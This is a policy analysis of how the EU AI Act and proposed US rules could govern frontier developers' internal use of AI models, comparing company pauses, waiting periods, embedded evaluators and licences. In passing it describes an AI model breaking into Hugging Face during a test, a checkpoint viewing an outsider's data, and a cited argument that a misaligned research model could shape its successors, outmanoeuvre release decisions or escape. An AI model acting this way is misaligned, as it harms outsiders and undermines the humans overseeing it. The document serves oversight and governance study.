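Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to anyone who places an AI system on the Union market or puts one into service in the Union, wherever they are based. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that this covers a developer that gives an in-house system to its European staff. The wording supports his interpretation because it does not require an outside customer.

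Two other parts of Article 2(1) extend the Act's reach over systems. Article 2(1)(b) covers anyone established or located in the Union who uses a system under their own authority. Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside the Union if their system's output is used in the Union. Output includes content, recommendations and decisions, so code and research results seem to qualify.

Pistillo also suggests that in-house use could itself count as placing a system on the market. The Act requires only that the system be supplied for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and another EU regulation defines a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. This is his weakest argument. He admits that it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

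### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company specifically develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim this exemption for a model that only its researchers use. But under Recital 25, the Act still covers other systems used in research, and it treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo therefore concludes that a model built to improve commercial products does not qualify.

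The Act defines neither scientific research nor product research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. In AI, scientific research might be training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw. Making better use of the chips that train the next commercial model would be product research.

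The comparison is more useful for judging purpose than scale. As Pistillo acknowledges, the Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly to include privately funded work and technological development. Purpose can also change. A developer might use a model to discover a new training method in a purely scientific project, then use that method in every later product.

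Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo reads this as covering the time before any deployment, internal or external, so the exemption ends when staff start using the system for their work. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. On this reading, OpenAI could argue that the exemption applied if its research model had not yet done any work for the company, but that argument would be much weaker if staff were already relying on the model.

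### Recital 97 and the dispute over models

For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions placing on the market but not putting into service. Pistillo relies on Recital 97 to address this gap. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model needs tools and permissions to do most useful work inside a company, so nearly every model in serious internal use is part of a system. If Article 3(11) covers that system, the duties on models would also apply.

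The same recital contains an exception, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties on models do not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes", if these are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises meetings would probably meet both conditions. A model that writes most of the code for the company's next product is much harder to call inessential, though the company could say that its engineers would otherwise have written the code, only more slowly. The company may also not know in advance whether its use will affect anyone's rights, as Anthropic found when its Opus 4.6 checkpoint viewed an outsider's data.

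The best case against coverage combines this exception with the text of the articles. In a single sentence, the legislators wrote "putting into service" for systems but omitted it for models, which looks deliberate. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model. Under Recital 97, the duties on models also begin once a model is on the market. The recital's rule on integrated models could then have the narrower purpose of stopping a company that sells a chatbot from claiming that it never marketed the model inside. Extending that rule to in-house tools would use a recital to add something the article leaves out. Pistillo himself rejects a broad reading of a different recital because that reading would conflict with Article 2(6).

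He replies that if in-house general-purpose models were excluded, the Act could oddly apply to internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not to those built on the most capable ones. This is a reasonable argument about the law's purpose, but as he notes, one commentary describes the duties on models as a light version of those on systems, so the result might be intentional.

Apollo Research's summary of the memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), still calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in Lawfare after the Hugging Face break-in, Andrš (2026) also argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release. She warns companies not to assume that whatever stays in-house is outside the Act, and considers the question especially important for AI systems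 that build their own successors.

### How the Commission reads the Act

Only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so its interpretation matters more than a commentator's. The Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

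The Commission's guidelines include some internal use among their examples of placing a model on the market, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains. The internal process must either be essential to providing a product or service to third parties or affect people's rights in the Union. These conditions reverse Recital 97's exception, which applies to internal processes that meet neither. Pistillo cites the same example as support but omits both conditions. On the Commission's reading, the Act probably covers a model used for much of the work of building a commercial product, but not one that staff use only for minor office tasks.

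The guidelines also define a model's life broadly, which may matter more in practice than the dispute over Recital 97. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training on vast amounts of data, and everything the developer later makes from that run counts as the same model. A helpful-only version of a model on sale in Europe is therefore legally the same model as the public one, and the developer must keep assessing its risks while staff use it. So the dispute over Recital 97 matters most for a model that comes from a separate training run and never reaches a European customer, such as OpenAI's research model in the July break-in.

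A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has met or will meet the compute threshold. It should estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run starts, so the notice may arrive months before any employee uses the model. California and New York may receive no notice until months after employees get access. But the European notice has to include little more than an estimate of the training compute and how the company calculated it. A company that never plans to market the model may also argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

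A company that does notify can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, but the guidelines rule out arguments based on safeguards. Strict limits on which employees can use the model would therefore probably not exempt it.

### An American developer with engineers in Dublin

Suppose an American company trains a model well above the European threshold in a separate run and never releases it. The model runs inside a coding agent on servers in Oregon. The company sells other AI products in Europe and has an office in Dublin.

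| Use | The agent, as a system | The model inside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dublin engineers use the agent to build products | Probably covered, as own use in the Union | Probably covered through Recital 97 |
| American staff use the agent, and Dublin engineers work with the code it writes | Probably covered, because its output is used in the Union | Doubtful |
| Neither the agent nor its output reaches the Union | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
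| Dublin researchers study a separate model built only for scientific experiments | Probably exempt under Article 2(6) | Probably exempt under Article 2(6) |

Pistillo uses a version of the second case to show how far the Act reaches, and for systems he seems to be right. Mondaq's *Enforcement And Transparency Obligations Under The EU AI Act* also says the Act applies to companies outside the EU that deploy systems whose output is used there. But Article 2(1)(c) mentions only systems. Under Recital 97, the Act covers the model only if the company has put the system into service or made it available on the market, and Article 3(11)'s definition of putting into service refers to own use "in the Union". The company could argue that its agent is in service only in Oregon. If that argument succeeded, the company would have few duties, because only the rules for systems would apply, and those are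 light for an ordinary coding agent.

In the third case, the company might still fall under the Act. If the agent writes code for a product sold in Europe, a regulator could treat that code as output used in the Union, although that reading would also cover a large share of the world's software companies. The Commission's test also includes internal processes that affect people's rights in the Union. An agent in Oregon that analysed the private behaviour of European users might meet that test even with no involvement from Dublin.

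A company that wanted to stay outside the Act could block its European staff from using the agent and its output. Those engineers would lose a useful tool, and the block would not make the model safer in Oregon.

### The Code of Practice and its missing report

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out measures that companies can adopt to comply with the Act's duties on models. Signing is voluntary. Its safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk and applies to covered models from development onwards.

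Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. Kwon and Casper explain that changes in a model's training compute, the compute used to run it, or its tools and permissions can require a new evaluation. Giving a model an hour to think instead of a minute could therefore require a new evaluation even if its weights stayed the same. Measure 4.2 allows a company to continue developing, marketing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

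The company itself decides what counts as "acceptable". Kwon and Casper worry that a developer could treat its own offices as a low-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there. The company also judges whether a change is large enough to undermine its earlier safety case, so many small changes might never lead to an update.

The Model Report is the most detailed document under the Code. It gives evaluation results, describes the company's past and expected uses of the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and compares the safeguards on different versions. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The report on a public model could therefore give the Commission some information about an unreleased model that helps to improve it.

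The Code implements the Act's duties on models, which apply once a model is on the market (Recital 97). It therefore requires a Model Report when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model that stays in-house, regulators mainly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its processes. Regulators would also receive reports of serious incidents, which the Code requires throughout a model's life.

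That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument that the Act covers internal use. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, as Kwon and Casper think it usually does, it should trigger the Model Report as well. If the Commission accepted the argument, it could ask for the report when staff started using the model, and it would probably have to, because companies have little reason to volunteer one.

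### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California.

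The Commission is not publicly known to have used these powers on an in-house model. The July break-in happened shortly before the powers took effect. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the break-in reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. One reason for doubt is that the break-in involved a mix of models. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 Sol to outside partners, and if that release included the EU market, the model's part in the break-in would be easier to bring under the Act. Whether the Act covers an incident caused only by a research model that no outsider had used would depend on the unresolved argument about Recital 97.

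A restriction on market access, like the ban in the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would not stop a company's own staff from using a model. A fine would put more pressure on the company if the Commission could show that the EU AI Act applied.

### How often companies delay European releases

Companies sometimes respond to European rules by delaying a model's release in Europe or withholding it there. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US release, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

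The delays rarely kept Europeans from the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index at the time. The UK never waited for such a model. The EU waited once, 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web application, although European software developers could build on the model as soon as American developers could.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases, or 82%, mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Another nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. These attributions rely on public sources, and a company that isn't ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator.

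GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This is only mildly reassuring because the Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for just the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. However, they limited some models, including Claude Mythos, to selected organisations, and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

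The study shows that companies can and sometimes do postpone rules triggered by release by delaying release in Europe. While European customers wait, the developer's staff can keep using the model. If the duty began with internal use, companies could not put off compliance this way. The wait might even be shorter, since the company would have done some of the work before launch. But the study compares Europe with the United States, so it cannot count models that companies kept in-house everywhere.

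## Checks before internal use: company promises and proposed rules

American and European law leaves most decisions about internal use to developers, so the main check before staff start using a new model is usually the developer's own safety policy.

### What the companies promise

Besides its review before employees use a model, OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models with "Critical" abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have reached that level in hacking and began requiring its strictest security for all work with them.

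Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wide staff use. It also plans to tighten its security and monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of its research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has covered some internal use since September 2025. Under the framework, if a model reaches the company's thresholds for AI research ability, the company should write a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are manageable) before "large-scale" internal deployment.

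Each company writes its own standard and decides whether a model meets it. The term "large-scale" is as vague as "extensively" in California's law. Even tests run in good faith can miss things, as OpenAI found with its long-horizon model. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A company therefore also has to be ready to stop using a model internally.

In 2025 Stix and colleagues proposed a fuller version of such a policy. Before internal use, the company would test a model for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. Each employee's level of access would depend on what they needed. An internal deployment team would monitor use, and a separate board would oversee the decisions. The company would also send the government a system card before internal use, and might get access to energy or help with security in return. Most of this would still depend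 on people the company pays, but the early system card would give officials something to check.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some internal work several times in 2026. It withdrew its long-horizon model from staff in the spring and restored limited access some weeks later. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after the July break-in. Many jobs involving Astra stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure systems. In September, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a real competitive cost.

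Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. By its own account, this was its largest delay, and no incident prompted it. It may extend the delay if its security and safety work is not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. But staff could keep using the models they already had, and smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

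These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop internal work without ruining itself, but weaker evidence that written promises caused the stops, since most of OpenAI's came after something had gone wrong. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

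The conditions for ending a pause are even less clear. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a literature search for conditions that a company must meet before it resumes. The search found no numbers and no solid framework, except for protecting model weights, for which RAND has defined five security levels. Company policies tend to require that risk fall to an "acceptable level" without defining what is acceptable. The author searched with Claude's help and may have missed something, but OpenAI's account of the long-horizon pause also lists new safeguards without giving a threshold they had to meet.

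One suggestion in the post is to set a stricter threshold for resuming work than for stopping it. For example, a company might stop when a monitor misses 5% of planted attacks and resume only when the miss rate falls to 1%. Otherwise a small improvement could restart the work, and the next bad result would stop it again.

A company that stops on its own is also at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from the research organisation GovAI, would have developers stop together. When a model failed a set of safety tests, its developer would pause some of its research and tell the others, who would pause related work. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Public pressure, a formal agreement, or a single auditor who tested every company's models could enforce this. In 2026 each company mostly decided for itself. OpenAI complained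 in November that it often made such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

Amodei hopes that good practices will spread by example, because companies copy practices that attract staff or customers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is also racing to build stronger models, which pushes its rivals to hurry too. Amodei no longer considers voluntary action enough. He wants binding rules, like those for aviation and medicines, because a single company that didn't follow good practices could endanger the public.

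### The proposals compared

The main proposals for binding rules differ in what triggers them and in how a company might avoid them. A checkpoint's fingerprint is a short code computed from its weights, and the code changes if any weight changes.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Duty | Who checks | Likeliest evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic company assessment | A date in the calendar | Show assessors the best internal models and how staff use them | Outside assessors | Start risky work between visits |
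| Embedded evaluator | Company is covered by the law | Give an outsider access like an employee's | The evaluator | Keep sensitive work in a team the evaluator can't see |
| Waiting period before research use | Training of a much more capable model ends | Wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build successors | An agency | Keep training, so that the model is never finished |
| Waiting period after filing | Company files a checkpoint's fingerprint | Wait before using that checkpoint | An auditor | Run a copy that nobody filed |
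| Nine-month rule | Use of a model in research | Use only models trained at least nine months earlier | An agency or auditor | Add new abilities to an old model |
| Released models only | Use of a model in research | Release it first | Largely the public | Release a weak or very expensive version |
| Licence | Planned training or use | Get permission first | An agency | Call the work an experiment |

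### Assessors who visit and assessors who stay

A periodic assessment covers the whole company, so it doesn't require anyone to name the day internal use began. For risks from misaligned models, METR considers periodic assessment much more promising than assessing a single model when it goes public. Its review of four companies in early 2026 showed that it is possible.

The main difficulty is the time between assessments. METR's assessment covered February and March, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in July. At the pace METR measured in October, Anthropic's models gain about 14 points on the company's capability index in six months, almost three times the average lead of its internal models over its public ones. A company could therefore change a great deal between twice-yearly assessments. A law could require an extra assessment after a serious incident or a large jump in capability.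 It could also remove companies' right to withdraw silently, which they had in METR's exercise.

An embedded evaluator covers the time between visits. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers accept such evaluators. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment of its models and safety practices by METR, and OpenAI let in outside assessors in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of his principles for legislation. Every frontier company would have to give them roughly the same access as an employee, which Diario TI compares to bank supervision.

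Unlike a date-based rule, someone inside the company can notice that a "trial" checkpoint has become a tool the whole research team relies on. They can read the logs, talk to the engineer who widened an agent's permissions, and ask better questions the next day.

METR's work at Anthropic, which involved refused requests and heavy redactions, shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement. A legal right of access would address the refusals, and a duty to report serious findings to an agency would reduce the harm from redactions. Evaluators may also grow too close to the companies they evaluate or hope to work for them. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though new evaluators would need time to learn how each company works.

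### Making a new model wait

Other proposals would restrict the use of each model to help build the next. Amodei would bar a company from using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He says that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but could soon, and that a delay would give people time to study each new model first.

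Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before wider internal use of models that advance the frontier, starting when training ends. During the wait, staff may use a model for security and safety research if the company finds it safe for internal use. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the choice of 14 days rather than 60 to 90 partly to pressure from investors, who want new models soon. Anthropic went public in November. Chief executive Dario Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents it from immediately using a new model to build the next.

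A wait slows the loop more when each cycle is shorter. Suppose a company's best model could help produce a better one in 60 days. Without a wait, the company could complete about six cycles a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about five, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

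The words "training ends" and "much more capable" leave loopholes. If a company used checkpoints in its research while training continued, the time limit might never begin. The company could also improve a model in ten small steps, none large enough to count as "much more capable." An agency could respond by comparing each model with the one researchers used 90 days earlier instead of with last week's version.

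Anna Wang's proposal avoids the first problem by counting time from when the company files a checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor. The auditor doesn't need the weights, so filing doesn't create another copy for thieves to target. In a later dispute, the auditor can compute the fingerprint of the model the staff are using and compare it with the one on file.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has suggested a stricter limit that would allow research to use only models trained at least nine months earlier. This would be simpler to apply than a capability test, if later training counted towards the model's date. At Anthropic's recent pace, its researchers would be using models about 21 index points behind its best, compared with about 7 points under a 90-day wait and 1 point under a 14-day wait. That pace would presumably fall if researchers had weaker tools,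 so these figures overstate the eventual gap.

### One model under a 10-day and a 90-day wait

Suppose a company finishes a checkpoint on 1 March 2027 and files its fingerprint that day. Only testers may run the checkpoint until the wait ends. A week later, the company trains the model further on programming tasks. This changes the weights, so the company has to file a second fingerprint.

| Event | 10-day wait | 90-day wait |
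| --- | --- | --- |
| Company files the first version | 1 March | 1 March |
| Staff may use the first version | 11 March | 30 May |
| Company files the retrained version | 8 March | 8 March |
| Staff may use the retrained version | 18 March | 6 June |
| A 20-working-day outside test of the first version ends | 26 March | 26 March |

The European Code of Practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Under the 10-day rule, staff would start using the first version 15 days before such a test ended. Testers' experience suggests that this is a problem. METR spent three weeks actively evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It had received the model four weeks before release, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model when the comparison was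 made. A 10-day wait would still allow ten times as much testing as the single day Mythos Preview got.

Under the 90-day rule, the test would end 65 days before staff could use the model. Evaluators could investigate anything odd, and the company could retrain the model and test it again, although the retrained version would start a new wait.

A company that retrained its model every week would not have to stop work under a 90-day wait before internal use. After the first 90 days, a new version would become available each week, so researchers would always be 90 days behind the newest model. The wait would improve safety only if someone used the time to examine the models. An auditor could not examine every weekly version in equal depth, but might test one thoroughly and check later ones for large changes.

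Fingerprints also cause problems when companies compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, as they often do. Compression changes the fingerprint but should barely change the model's behaviour, so a sensible rule would let the auditor approve such copies quickly. A more serious problem is that the fingerprint stays the same if staff let the model work on an answer for an hour instead of a minute, or give it permission to start training runs, even though the risk increases. The filing would therefore have to include the model's main tools, permissions and computation limits, and large changes to these would require a new wait.

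The auditor also has to know what is running on the company's chips, because a fingerprint can prove that two files match but can't reveal a file the auditor was never told about. An embedded evaluator with access to the computing logs would make it much harder for the company to use a model secretly, so the two proposals work better together.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

If the company in the example released its model six weeks after training, customers would have it on 12 April, 48 days before the 90-day rule let the company's own researchers use it. Brinton would require companies to release a model before using it for research. The public could then study every model being used to help build the next one.

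*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog from the summer of 2026, supports a similar order, with checks before internal use, for models that can fully or nearly automate AI research. Its main argument is that if a company puts a model with bad aims in charge of research, the model can shape the aims of its successors, so a check when a successor goes public may come too late. By then the successor might appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release, or escape. Late release also gives society less time to understand what is coming. The post therefore warns against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

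A release-first rule could lead companies to release dangerous models. A company that badly wanted to use a model for research would have a strong reason to release it, and could play down its dangers to do so. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to either release Mythos Preview, giving attackers access to the model's hacking ability, or do without the company's best research tool.

According to the post, Mythos carried little risk of a global catastrophe and Anthropic should have released it soon after training, but delaying the release of stronger models probably reduces misuse in the short term. Biological weapons are a particular worry because they are harder to defend against than hacking, though refusals can block much of the dangerous help without hurting defenders.

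On its own, a rule that companies must release a model before using it internally seems to fail against this objection, because the reward for releasing is greatest for the most capable models. The rule becomes defensible if a model must also meet a safety standard before release. A model that failed the standard would then be unavailable to customers and for research. The post suggests that a model too risky to use anywhere may also be too dangerous to train, because someone could steal it or it could persuade people to deploy it.

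Another difficulty is that once a model is public, rival companies can use it in their own research or train models on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but still argues that the benefits are larger. Anthropic restricts the use of Fable 5 for frontier research, which reduces the problem. But a company under Brinton's rule could use such restrictions to release a model that outsiders can't properly study. The rule would need to define how much access counts as a release and say whether the company may use a helpful-only version that no customer can get.

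### Licences, powers to stop, and private verification

A licence requires a company to get permission before it acts. Amodei wants something slightly less restrictive. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and government agencies or licensed private testers would examine their models. The work could go ahead by default, but the authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

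Dean Ball opposes licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, which he wrote after Anthropic announced Mythos and before he joined OpenAI. He compares licensing to the approval of medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He doubts that one body could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology, because they are so varied. He expects AI companies and anti-AI groups to put pressure on that body, whose decisions would affect much of the economy, and he considers this too much power in one place.

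He also rejects leaving the industry alone. He would adopt transparency rules like California's nationwide and fund government testing for national security risks. Private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute would inspect the largest developers much as auditors do, checking whether their safeguards match their claims.

In June 2026 Ball argued that the United States already had licensing in practice. The government had revoked public access to Fable and limited GPT-5.6 to a few companies, but had set no standard that a developer could meet. Until it set one, he wrote in Hyperdimensional, it would refuse every request for a general release. The government also lacked the staff to write a good standard. It hired an expert from the industry to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and fired him within days, and the centre's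 remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos.

Ball's objection about scope is strongest against a licence to release a model, because customers may use it for almost anything. A licence for internal research would raise narrower questions, such as who can use the model, what it can change, and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. His objection about missing standards applies fully to both kinds of licence. Without an agreed test, an official will either approve everything or block everything, so this objection rules out a general licensing system for now. A power to stop particular uses is easier to defend, because the agency can start with clear failures, such as an agent running without a monitor.

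The shortage of government staff is a reason to use private verifiers, and the number of teams required looks manageable. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. At that rate, one team could complete four or five assessments a year, so assessing five to ten companies twice a year would take three to five teams. Each team would need to be larger than METR's, which assessed only the pace of research. An agency would still need enough experts to recognise a poor audit.

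Private verifiers can have conflicts of interest too. A verifier may go easy on a developer if it depends on that developer's fees, or on its goodwill for access. The second conflict can arise even when the verifier, like METR, takes no fee. To make verifiers less dependent on the companies they inspect, an agency could choose them and pay them from a levy on the industry, and a law could give them a right of access.

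OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of capability thresholds, without requiring a licence. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such thresholds could apply whether or not the company planned to release the model.

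Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay doesn't specify who would check compliance, what the penalty would be or where the first threshold would lie. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Staff could therefore make a model much more capable by letting it think longer, without approaching a threshold. Amodei welcomes the measure as a step towards a common scale, but his own proposal for capability thresholds contains no figures either.

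### Nuclear plants and medicines

An American nuclear plant has federal inspectors on site, much like embedded evaluators, and also needs a federal licence before it can operate. Before testing a new medicine on people, a drug company must send the FDA its plan and early safety data, then usually wait 30 days. The trial can start unless the agency orders a hold. The first trials normally involve few people, and larger ones depend on the results.

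The medicines example shows that a check before internal use need not amount to a full licensing system. The 30-day wait gives officials time to object without requiring them to certify that the drug is safe. A developer could similarly notify an agency before internal use, start with a few closely monitored employees, and expand access if nothing went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this voluntarily.

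But a company may retrain an AI model every day, while a drug stays the same molecule throughout its trial. Nuclear engineers can compare temperature and radiation with agreed limits, but no comparable limit exists for how much freedom an AI agent should have. A drug trial mainly endangers volunteers who have agreed to take part, but Hugging Face's customers had not agreed to any risk. Most importantly, unlike an untested medicine, an AI model can help its maker develop the next one during the inspection, unless the rules restrict its use in research.

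Stix and colleagues reviewed several industries, including nuclear research and medicines, but focused on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they thought most similar to AI in how quickly and widely harm can spread and how hard it is to reverse. Rules in such fields restrict who inside an organisation may handle the dangerous material. This suits internal use better than a single approval does, because a laboratory needs strict access rules whether or not it sells anything.

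### Safety research, defenders and foreign rivals

Researchers have to run a model to study its flaws, so a complete ban on internal use during a waiting period would stop the work meant to make the model safer. This problem rules out a complete ban, but not a restriction on using the model to build its successors. Anthropic's 14-day trial allows safety research, and when OpenAI moved its paused work to more secure systems in August, it moved safety and alignment work first.

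The exemption creates a loophole, because much research improves both safety and capability. A method that makes training more stable, for example, could prevent odd behaviour and also make the next model more capable. If companies could label their own projects, they would probably overuse the "safety" label. An agency could instead list the permitted tasks, such as testing for deception or finding security flaws, and an embedded evaluator could check a sample of what the agents did.

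Defenders face a similar problem. Early access to Mythos Preview gave companies such as JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft a head start on repairing software. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Mozilla estimated in September that competing open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A 90-day wait that also covered defensive work could use up about three of those months. An exemption limited to tested models and named partners would again solve this. Research that improves future models would still be delayed, but the delay wouldn't stop anyone from fixing software now.

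The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer with an exemption. Many open-weight models come from China, where an American rule would not apply. Anthropic has argued that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced developers in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Amodei would combine his rules with controls on chip exports and limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. These measures might preserve an American lead, but they don't ensure that foreign developers follow the same precautions.

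How much this matters depends on how much the rule would slow a company down. Company assessments and embedded evaluators take some staff time but need not slow research much, and better security makes it harder for rivals to steal a model. A 14-day wait is short compared with a four-month lead. A 90-day wait is a bigger setback because it applies to each new model, and a company might lose more of its lead each time. The longer wait would be easier to justify if the government could shorten it when a rival was close, though companies would then have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals were.

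The nine-month rule is the weakest of the proposals. Open-weight competitors would be only about six months behind Anthropic's internal models, even after adding the roughly two months by which those models lead its public ones. An American researcher restricted to models at least nine months old could therefore have weaker tools than a researcher in a country without the rule. That seems enough reason to reject it as a rule for one country, though an agreement that also covered the leading Chinese developers would avoid this problem.

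Companies' commercial interests complicate all of these arguments. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, interviewed by Tom's Hardware, thinks many of the developers' safety concerns are genuine but notes that cheaper competitors threaten their business. The developers could gain from rules that burden open-weight models, and could also invoke foreign competition to avoid rules on their own internal use. A legislature can partly account for this by asking which proposals would burden their own supporters. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would burden Anthropic considerably if it became law, much more than the company's 14-day trial does.
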